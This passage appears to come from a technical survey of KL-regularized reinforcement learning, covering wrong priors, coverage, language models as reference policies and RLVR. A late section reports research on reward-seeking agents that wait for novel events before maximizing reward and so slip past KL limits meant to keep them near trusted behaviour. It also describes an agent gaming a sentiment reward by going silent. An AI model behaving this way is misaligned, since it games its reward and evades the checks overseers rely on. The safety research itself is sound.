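The effect of a wrong prior can change abruptly as the error grows. In an experiment in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026), the best option gave an average reward of 0.6 and the next best gave 0.5. The learner had 500 earlier observations of each option from a related task, and it added an allowance for the difference between the two tasks. When the allowance was slightly too small, the learner underestimated the best option's average reward but still put it above 0.5. Its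 regret grew logarithmically and stayed below that of a learner with no earlier data. When the error was large enough to put the best option at or below 0.5, the learner chose the second-best option almost every time, and its regret grew linearly.

The harm was smaller when the earlier data came from an agent that had been trying to do well. In the severe case, the best option in the new task had looked poor in the old one, so the agent had rarely tried it and had collected few misleading observations about it.

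### How well the data cover the best policy

Waiting times describe a single action. For whole policies, researchers use a coverage coefficient, which compares how often the target policy takes an action with how often that action appears in the data. At the door with β = 4, the target policy goes east with probability 0.69 and the prior does so with probability 0.04, so the ratio is about 17.

Coverage matters only if the prior determines what the agent sees. *Sharp Sample Complexity* studies a learner that may test any action in any state as often as it likes, much as Fox and colleagues' grid experiments did. In the notation used here, the number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

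K H³ / ( ε × max(ε, 1/β) )

where K is the number of state-action pairs and ε is the shortfall the designer will accept, provided that ε is small. The prior does not appear in this formula, even if it gives some actions an extremely small probability. With free sampling, then, a wrong prior changes which policy the agent aims for but does not raise this worst-case data requirement.

When the learner must instead work from a fixed set of records, Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the hardest problems require the same number of samples multiplied by the coverage coefficient. Liu's method achieves this up to logarithmic factors when the penalty is strong. The method is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its estimates for actions with few observations. Taking every estimate at face value is simpler, but it can fail on records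 collected by the prior when the penalty is weak and one state has many rarely tried actions, because some of those actions will look good by luck, as in the winner's curse.

Deliberate exploration can partly make up for poor coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a learner that draws complete answers from a pretrained language model and can ask for a score on each. In hard cases, a standard method that only samples from its current policy needs at least as many scores as the coverage coefficient or e^(βR), whichever is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward. Methods that seek out informative answers avoid this requirement, but Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework must still draw about that many answers from the model. Exploration therefore reduces the amount of feedback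 needed, which is often expensive, but doesn't remove the computing time needed to draw the answers.

The term e^(βR) appears because the penalty limits how far the target policy can move from the prior. With β = 4 and R = 1, the target can raise an action's probability to at most about 55 times its probability under the prior. A smaller β lowers this factor and makes the target easier to learn, but it also increases the lasting bias.

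### When the best action has probability zero

If ρ(a\*|s) is zero, the limit on excess cost is infinite, but the actual loss depends on the alternatives. At the door, where moving east has a cost of 1 and every other move has a cost of 2, an agent that can't go east loses one step on each visit. If the door were the only way out, the agent would never finish. SoftPipe's comparison on data preparation falls between these extremes because the excluded sequence was only slightly better than the permitted ones.

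*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a prior of finite strength with a prohibition in a model where a line of agents can die out. Suppose people want the agent to carry out a disputed task in 5% of cases. With a finite prior, the probability of acting stays above zero. The line survives, and the probability gradually approaches 5%, although a stronger prior causes more regret along the way. An agent under a prohibition never breaks a correct rule, but if the rule is mistaken, the line ends the first time the task is needed.

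Rounding can also turn a soft prior into a prohibition. If a Gaussian prior over motor commands has a variance of 0.001, its density at a distance of 0.5 from the centre is about 10⁵⁴ times smaller than at the centre. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a ratio this small to zero unless the program works with logarithms.

### Confidence where there are no demonstrations

Working with logarithms avoids the zero but leaves a very large penalty. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) traced unstable training to such penalties in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They studied a common way to obtain a prior for a robot, by recording an expert and training a neural network to predict the expert's action in each state. The network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over actions.

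If the agent's policy is also a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², and the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², then

KL(π‖ρ) = log(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the agent's and prior's means differ by 0.5 and the agent's variance is 0.01. The divergence is 12.5 if the prior's variance is also 0.01, and about 128 if it is 0.001. The gradient that pulls the agent's action towards the prior's mean is (μ₀ − a)/σ₀², so reducing the prior's variance from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the pull ten times as strong. As the prior's variance approaches zero, both the divergence and the gradient grow without limit.

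A small variance is reasonable where the expert always did the same thing, but Rudner and colleagues found that the network's variance shrank further in states the expert had never visited. Training fits the network to the demonstrated states and does not directly constrain its output elsewhere. The prior's mean in the unvisited states was often poor, and because the variance there was so small, the penalty forced the agent to copy those poor actions.

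To check the cause, they took a prior whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and reduced only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and 0.001. With smaller variances, the penalties and gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell. With even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

To fix this, they replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them. The agent then follows the expert closely in familiar states and is nearly free to explore elsewhere.

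They tested this on three simulated walking robots and a simulated five-fingered hand, with six random seeds per experiment. With the hand, the agent had to rotate a pen to match a target or unlatch and open a door, and it received a reward only for success. It had 25 demonstrations of each task. On the door task, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many.

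A further test on the door task changed only the prior's variance. Every prior used the Gaussian process's mean actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80% of the time. The trained agent succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks, including those from two standard methods for estimating uncertainty, its success rate never exceeded 20% and later declined. A poor variance thus made the trained agent much worse than the prior it started from.

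These neural-network variances already had a floor of about 0.01, so a floor alone is not enough. A floor limits the penalty, but the prior still pulls the agent towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. A Laplace distribution, which declines more slowly than a bell curve, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The Gaussian process makes training slower. On one walking task with 15,000 recorded steps from 15 demonstrations, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Using a single demonstration of 1,000 steps reduced this to 16 seconds and worked as well as using all 15. With all 15, the neural-network methods were also competitive, so the choice of model mattered much less than on the door task. Rudner and colleagues leave learning from camera images to later work, because distance between states is harder to define there.

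### How close a prior has to be

Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, asked how good a prior must be to improve on a uniform one. They measured a prior's quality by its total variation distance from the best policy, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the best policy always takes a\* in state s, the distance is 1 − ρ(a\*|s), where ρ is the prior. With four actions, this is 0.75 for a uniform prior and 0.96 for a prior that gives a\* a probability of 0.04.

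Their limit on the agent's final error is proportional to a factor κ, averaged over all states, and their limit on the number of training steps is proportional to the square of that average. With n actions,

κ = 2nρ(a\*|s) / ( 2nρ(a\*|s) − 1 )

The table gives the values for four actions when the prior is equally good in every state.

| Prior probability of the best action | κ | Limit on training steps, relative to a uniform prior |
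|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.20 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 (uniform) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.33 |

The designer's prior improves on the uniform prior only if it gives the best action a probability above 1/n. Even a perfect prior lowers the limit on training steps only by a factor of about three, and Moskovitz and colleagues call the gains relatively small. The possible harm is much larger, because κ grows without limit as ρ(a\*|s) falls towards 0.125 in even one state, and so its average does too.

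The theorem gives no guarantee at 0.04, while the earlier argument gave a finite limit of 16.1. The two results concern different penalties. Moskovitz and colleagues penalise KL(ρ‖π), with the prior first, which is large when the agent neglects actions that the prior favours. G-learning penalises KL(π‖ρ), which is large when the agent takes actions that the prior makes unlikely. The earlier limit also applies to an agent that has finished learning, while the theorem covers gradient training.

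They also tested how errors enter a prior that an agent builds up from earlier tasks. In each task, the agent moved left or right down a small tree to find hidden rewards. The best move was the same across tasks in the upper part of the tree and varied further down. Their method records which action was best in each state in earlier tasks and makes that action the default there. After only one or two tasks, this could put all the probability on a wrong action, so the method starts with a spread-out default and sharpens it as tasks accumulate. Over 20 random seeds, it solved the tasks more consistently than the alternatives. Some alternatives trained the default on the agent's behaviour from the start of each task, when that behaviour was still poor. One of them improved when it started training the default later in each task.

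### Weakening a wrong prior

Raising β is the most direct way to reduce lasting bias. At γ = 0.95, the upper bound on excess cost falls below 1 once β exceeds 28 for a uniform prior over four actions, 64 for a prior that gives the best action probability 0.04, and 138 for one that gives it 0.001. Under the schedule β = kt, an agent with the 0.04 prior therefore takes 2.3 times as long to reach this guarantee as an agent with the uniform prior. In Fox and colleagues' two noisy grids, β ended at 25 and 12.5, below all three thresholds.

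Raising β also gives up some of the benefit of the penalty. In the formula for free sampling, the number of samples needed grows with β until 1/β falls below ε, after which it stays at K H³/ε², the same as without any penalty. Rana and colleagues note that gradually loosening the constraint lets a robot improve on a poor prior, but the designer has to choose the rate carefully.

Mixing in a uniform distribution helps with slow discovery and exclusion. With a weight of 0.1 on the uniform part, the new prior over four actions is

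ρ′(a|s) = 0.9 ρ(a|s) + 0.025

Mixing in the uniform distribution raises the prior of a best action from 0.001 to 0.026. The average wait drops from 1,000 tries to 39, and the limit on excess cost at β = 4 drops from 34.5 to 18.3. An action with a prior of zero becomes available again. If the original prior was right, the mixture does little harm, because it adds at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105, to the information cost of any action. But it also gives every dangerous action a probability of at least 0.025, so the designer should spread the uniform part only over actions that are safe to try.

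Both remedies treat all states alike, though a prior is often good in some states and bad in others. Centa and Preux therefore give each state its own weight, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the agent's reward bonus for following the prior. The agent learns these weights while it learns the task. In each state, it compares its value estimate with the observed reward plus the value of the next state, and adjusts the weight so that the bonus accounts for as much of the difference as possible.

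Centa and Preux tested the effect of a wrong prior on 1,000 randomly generated 20 by 20 grids. For each grid, they trained a Q-learning agent, used its policy as the prior and then corrupted the prior in one of two ways. Random corruption replaced the prior's advice with adversarial advice in 15%, 30% or 50% of steps. Structural corruption replaced it on every visit to 3, 5 or 10 chosen states, most of them near the best route. They argue that structural corruption is more realistic because a flawed teacher tends to be wrong about particular situations.

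The original agents had visited about 130 states in training, but three bad states were enough to make the ordinary methods learn more slowly than an agent with no prior. The adaptive methods still beat the agent with no prior when there were three bad states, and were considerably more robust than the ordinary methods with 5 or 10. With an uncorrupted prior, they did as well as the ordinary methods.

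*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) found a similar difference between random and systematic errors. At worst, an expert who made random mistakes didn't help the learner, but one who usually acted as if in a different world could leave the learner worse off than with no expert.

The learned weights only roughly separate good advice from bad. With three corrupted states, the average weight was 0.30 in those states and 0.43 in the others. All weights began at 0.5 and stayed close to it in states with few visits. Most of the bad advice therefore kept considerable influence, and the method needs experience in a state before it can discount the prior there.

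In tests on five simulated robots, with 20 random seeds each, the ordinary method made no progress in two tasks, while the adaptive method outperformed learning without a prior in four. The designer still has to choose how fast the weights change. Fast changes worked best in the two tasks where the ordinary method failed, and slower changes generally worked well where it succeeded.

An agent can also learn from a flawed teacher's results without copying its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model supplies an advice policy for small grid worlds. The method estimates the policy's returns and uses them as the agent's initial values, so a bad action by the teacher starts with a low value. The paper's methods also use the advice to guide exploration, and they still sped up learning when the researchers made the advice substantially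 worse.

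## Priors learned from data, other tasks and language models

A designer who can't say how often each action is useful may still have policies that an agent learned on related tasks. Those policies show how often the agent took each action, so the designer can fit a prior to them.

### The best prior for several tasks

Suppose an agent has several tasks in the same maze, task w comes up with probability p(w), and the agent has learned a policy π_w for each one. The designer wants a single prior for all the tasks that makes the average KL cost as low as possible. Let m(a|s) = Σ p(w) π_w(a|s) be the weighted average of the task policies in some state. For any prior ρ,

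Σ p(w) KL(π_w‖ρ) = Σ p(w) KL(π_w‖m) + KL(m‖ρ)

Only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero when ρ equals m. The best prior is therefore the weighted mixture of the task policies.

Suppose the agent has to leave by a north exit in 75% of episodes and by an east door in the other 25%. The table gives the agent's two policies when it is in one particular cell, and the average KL divergence when each distribution is used as the prior.

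| Distribution | North | East | South | West | Average cost as a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for the north exit | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Policy for the east door | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Mixture | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The weights can change from cell to cell. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) shows that each task's weight is its probability given what has happened so far in the episode. If the agent passes through this cell three times as often on its way to the east door as in the other task, the two tasks become equally likely there, and the mixture gives north and east 0.47 each. An agent following the mixture would behave as if it had picked a task at random and then carried it out.

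The task policies in turn depend on the prior through the usual policy formula, so Tirumala and colleagues alternate between improving the policies under the current prior and refitting the prior to the new policies. The exact weights are hard to compute, so in practice they train a network to predict the task policies' actions.

### Hiding the goal from the prior

The mixture is useful because the prior doesn't know which task the agent has. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* that a prior with all the policy's information would copy the policy. The penalty would then be zero and no longer affect learning.

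*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* hides part of the state from the prior. In one task, a simulated body has to walk to a target. The prior receives the body's joint positions and velocities but not the target's location, so it can learn how to walk but not where to go. In a visual maze, the prior learns mostly to move forward, with occasional turns. The prior and the policy learn at the same time, and the method sped up learning considerably on some tasks.

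The designer determines what the prior can learn by choosing which information to hide from it. A prior given only past actions can learn habits such as smooth movement. If it is also given information about nearby objects, it can learn how to handle them.

When the goal is hidden, the average KL penalty of the mixture, 0.41 in the table, is the mutual information between the task and the move, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The agent is therefore penalised for letting its behaviour depend on the goal.

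Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, applied the same idea within a single task by hiding the whole state from the prior. The prior is then the same distribution over actions in every state, and the best such prior is the agent's average action distribution over the states it visits. With this prior, the penalty equals 1/β times the mutual information between states and actions. In the maze where east is the correct move in 4% of cells and the other moves are correct equally often, a perfect agent that visited all cells equally would learn a prior of 0.04 for east and 0.32 for each other move. A designer who already knew the 4% figure would get the same prior from the maximum-entropy principle.

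Their agent, MIRL, moves its prior slightly towards its current policy at every step. It also draws its exploratory moves from the prior and raises β on Fox and colleagues' linear schedule. In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells with the goal at the right-hand end, it learned to go right sooner than Q-learning and soft Q-learning. Such a prior could suppress rare but essential actions, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested MIRL on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent has to move left exactly once. It did about as well as the other methods there. Across 19 Atari games, MIRL significantly outperformed both a deep Q-network and soft Q-learning with a uniform prior.

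More recent methods take the prior from a planner. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, the planner simulates many action sequences in a learned model of the environment and gives more weight to those with higher returns. The resulting distribution over the next action becomes the prior for a policy network, which in turn generates sequences for the planner to evaluate. Earlier methods either trained the network without reference to the planner or made it copy the planner. Intermediate penalties for deviating from the prior led to faster learning and better final performance than either extreme, and they succeeded on some tasks where both extremes failed. The stored planner outputs come from many older versions of the planner, so the method fits a separate network to them and uses that network as the prior.

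### Everything known and nothing more

Whether a learned prior meets Fox and colleagues' rule depends on what the designer counts as knowledge. If the designer knows how often each action is right in every state, those frequencies determine the whole distribution, and maximizing entropy cannot change it. A mixture fitted to many well-solved tasks comes close to providing those frequencies.

With few tasks, the mixture can be overconfident. If the agent had trained until both policies in the example were nearly deterministic, the mixture would give south a probability close to zero based on only two tasks. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary observation of each of the four possible moves, would give south a probability of 1/6.

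Policies also pick up habits that have nothing to do with the task. Where north and west are equally good, a trained agent may always go north because it happened to try north first, and the fitted prior will then favour north in later tasks. When the prior and the policy are learned together, an early mistake affects the agent through both its value estimates and the prior. This fits Moskovitz and colleagues' finding that one such method improved when it started training the prior later in each task.

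### Language models as priors

A language model is already a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict human text and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and a frozen copy serves as the prior, which most papers call the reference policy.

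If we treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action with reward r(x,y), the best policy has the familiar form:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

The penalty's weight is again 1/β, so a weight of 0.1 means β = 10. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the KL divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The objective is therefore the same whether the penalty is defined over answers or tokens.

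*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) applies the Bayesian reading of this formula to language models, with the reference model as the prior. The earlier objection still holds, since raising β is not evidence. The reference model's probabilities do have a factual meaning, because they predict what people would write. But a common answer may be wrong, and the model reproduces human errors and turns of phrase along with human knowledge. As a prior for solving problems, it therefore includes much that is not knowledge about the task.

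Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, point out that the ideal policy keeps the variety of the reference model's correct answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method with probability 0.06 and by another with probability 0.02. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 4, the ideal policy succeeds 83% of the time and still uses the first method three times as often as the second. On programming contests, models trained with their algorithm were more likely than those trained with PPO to produce at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

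Rarer successes require a larger β. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, β = 4 raises the success rate only to about one in 18,000, and success becomes as likely as failure only when β reaches 13.8. An answer with zero prior probability stays impossible, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A softmax doesn't produce exact zeros, but long answers can have extremely small probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

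### What the penalty protects

Early work on training language models this way mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the rewards come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. This reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training examples, and an agent trained only to maximise its score will find such text. According to Brown and colleagues, the penalty keeps answers plausible under the fine-tuned model, which guards against degenerate text.

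For mathematics and programming, developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. An incorrect answer can't earn a high reward just by sounding good, so the original reason for the penalty is weaker. Several recent training recipes reduce or drop the penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes methods that omit it and instead limit the size of each update and select training prompts carefully. These methods still start from the pretrained model and learn from the answers it samples, so the model continues to influence what they can find.

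The weights that developers use are often tiny. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared two weights using GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The default weight of 0.001 preserved the model's ability to solve problems by itself, while a weight of 0.1 lowered its score by more than five percentage points compared with plain GRPO.

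The policy formula helps explain the difference. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty applies to the whole answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a success rate of one in a million rises to only about 2%. With a weight of 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly limits which policy training could reach, though it can still slow the model's drift during training.

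Dropping the penalty can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. Those models learned from scratch, and the penalty kept each update close to the policy that had just generated the data. The result therefore supports keeping updates small, but it doesn't show whether staying close to a pretrained model helps.

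The penalty also does not reliably preserve variety. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that KL(π‖ρ) penalises a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but hardly penalises it for ceasing to give answers that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers and the trained model always gives one of them, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. At a weight of 0.001, the resulting penalty is less than half a percent of the reward for one correct answer. *ARMOR* also tried a weight of 1, which penalised every change from the reference model, including the useful ones.

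### Moving the reference

A fixed reference hinders a model more as the model improves. *VIMPO* (2026) lists its own frozen reference and constant weight as a limitation, because later progress may require behaviour for which the reference is a poor guide. The survey describes training runs that stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

One remedy is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the trained model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this after extended training led to a sudden drop in programming scores. In other runs, progress levelled off while the divergence jumped. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's internal state together restored stability and allowed further improvement.

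If the first stage reaches its optimum, the policy formula implies that resetting the reference to the trained policy makes it proportional to ρ exp(βr). A second stage with the same rewards then leads to ρ exp(2βr), so n stages have the same effect as a single stage with n times the β. Resetting the reference is therefore equivalent to raising β during training, which Fox and colleagues did in their grids. It also removes any fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original.

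*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses a reference policy that keeps changing. When a language model works as an agent, one episode can take minutes, so copies of the model generate episodes while the main model continues to learn. Zhang penalises the main model's divergence from whichever copy produced the data, so the method needs no separate reference model. This kind of prior stabilises learning but contains no lasting knowledge about good behaviour.

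### Can training reach answers the base model almost never gives?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass@1 of 0.01 on a problem has a pass@256 of 0.92.

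Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for the sceptical view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that the base model could already produce the reasoning in the answers of models trained with reinforcement learning. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms gave similar results, but distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

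In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on two years of the AIME competition and on the MATH500 problem set. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, but a version with occasional help from a teacher raised it by 9.8 points.

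They explain that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, because no answer scores above the average. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct one.

To get past this, Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They chose ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve within 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems before resuming ordinary GRPO, and ran this procedure for three rounds. Training on the teacher's solutions made some rare answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen. The gain came from combining the two methods, so it does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have found the answers.

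In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) attribute that ceiling to how the task is presented to the model. A language model solving a puzzle usually sees the starting position and a list of its moves so far, and has to work out the current position from them. Yuan and Xie instead showed it the current position before each move. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model both ways with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and measured its success rate on three kinds of puzzle.

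| Puzzle | List of past moves | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

A much smaller test gave the same result. The agent had to learn a sequence of ten choices between two actions, and any mistake sent it back to the start. A network that saw its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions had not learned it after 800,000.

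These results show that a low ceiling need not come from reinforcement learning itself. They don't show whether training took the model beyond the base model's abilities, because showing the model the position also changes the prior. The untrained model might have solved more Sokoban puzzles too if it had seen the board, but the table compares only the two trained versions.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the optimal policy under the KL objective raises the success rate on every problem where that rate is above 0 and below 1. At β = 4, for instance, a rate of 1% becomes 36%. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed must therefore come from the training process. One likely cause is that the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, as in the earlier case of agents that stopped choosing "descend" before they reached the stairs.

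*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses this effect in a setting where all prompts share a set of strategies. It proves that once the strategies specialise, any update that raises average pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. Suppose algebra solves 90% of problems and geometry the other 10%, and the base model picks algebra 60% of the time and geometry otherwise, whatever the problem. Training it to pick algebra 99.9% of the time raises average pass@1 from 0.58 to 0.90. But it also lowers the chance of solving a geometry problem within 256 attempts from nearly 1 to 0.23, and average pass@256 from nearly 1 to 0.92. A model that recognised geometry problems and chose its strategy accordingly would avoid this loss.

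RLVR training is most likely to harm performance on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts prompts by how often the base model succeeds and notes that it has little performance to lose on problems that are far too hard for it. The paper's remedy is meant to preserve the rare successes during training, and the paper does not claim that it discovers new kinds of solution.

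Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 0.23, so it will often appear unsolvable in these tests. If training raises the success rate to 2%, pass@256 rises to 0.99. One researcher could call this a new ability, and another a more reliable use of an old one. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the number of answers a learner must draw supports the sceptics in hard cases, but it is a worst-case result, and practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve. The evidence best supports the limited claim that ordinary RLVR on small models with a few hundred attempts per problem mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

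### A trusted model as a limit on behaviour

If people trust the reference model to avoid some kind of harm, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how often the trained agent can cause it. Suppose the reference model causes a certain accident in one episode in a million. If the total divergence over an episode is at most 0.1, the agent can cause the accident in at most about 1.2% of episodes. With a limit of 1, the maximum is about 9.5%, and with a limit of 13.8, the agent can cause the accident in every episode. If the reference model never causes the accident, an agent with a finite divergence from it never does either.

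The reference model is usually only an imitation of the people whose behaviour is trusted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can make a limit on the agent's divergence from the reference model unreliable. A good predictor is uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the people would never take. A reward-seeking agent can then make those actions common. For example, if the imitation gives a probability of 0.005 to an action that people never take, it is still very close to the people by the usual measure of prediction error. Yet an agent that copies the imitation exactly has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitation is zero.

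Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the people's behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising reward. Both fit past data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ times the first one's. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a total divergence from the predictor of at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 in natural-log units, over the rest of its life.

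More training data hardly helps. It will include some events that had never happened before, but the complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, also played by Mixtral, and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They found a constant penalty hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 per 256-token episode.

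With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent spent much of its budget at the start of the conversation, because silence is easy to predict once it is established. With a budget of 10, the agent only partly learned to stay silent. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 89% of comparisons with a budget of 20 and 85% with a budget of 10.

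A divergence of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that the model of people does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence.

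The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a modest budget to turn an unlikely but simple pattern into its normal behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The ideal predictor can't be built. Silence is simple, but not for the reason given in the theorem, which is that policies with nearly the highest reward have short descriptions. The outcome was also poor teaching rather than a catastrophe.

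Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers every explanation of the people's behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the agent diverges from the people no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit systems that might otherwise exceed human performance.

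This reverses the advice of Cromwell's rule, because here the zeros in the prior are what prevent the harm.

### Masks on tokens

Developers control the format of a language model's output by setting the probability of some tokens to zero. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program checks at each step which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, such as a valid computer file or an entry from a fixed list, and masks the rest. The text is then certain to have the right form if the model finishes it.

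A mask preserves the proportions among the permitted options at each choice, but it can greatly distort them over several tokens. Suppose a medical form accepts only "No fever" and "High fever". The model starts with "No" 90% of the time, but then nearly always continues with "information" and writes "fever" only 1% of the time. It starts with "High" 10% of the time and then writes "fever" 90% of the time.

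| Entry | Model without a mask | Model's valid entries only | With a token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| High fever | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

The mask allows both first words, so "No" keeps its 90% probability, and "fever" is then the only word allowed. The model therefore writes "No fever" 90% of the time, even though it mostly had no information. Without the mask, 91% of its valid entries would report a high fever.

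To keep the right proportions, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, will end with a valid text. That chance is 0.01 after "No" and 0.9 after "High", but the mask uses 1 for both. The token-level formula in *Soft Policy Optimization* looks ahead in a similar way, weighting each token by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. A simpler method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid entries, which takes about ten attempts per valid entry in this example. The mask causes little distortion if the model nearly always writes valid text without it. Here, the best solution is probably to add "No information" to the form.

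Agents that use websites can combine a mask with a soft prior. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether such agents can reuse learned procedures after a site changes, for example when a pop-up window blocks the page. The paper's method checks which candidate actions are possible on the current page and then ranks the candidates, leaving the library of learned procedures unchanged. In the theoretical version, the library supplies a soft prior over the available actions, so recent experience can overturn an outdated preference.
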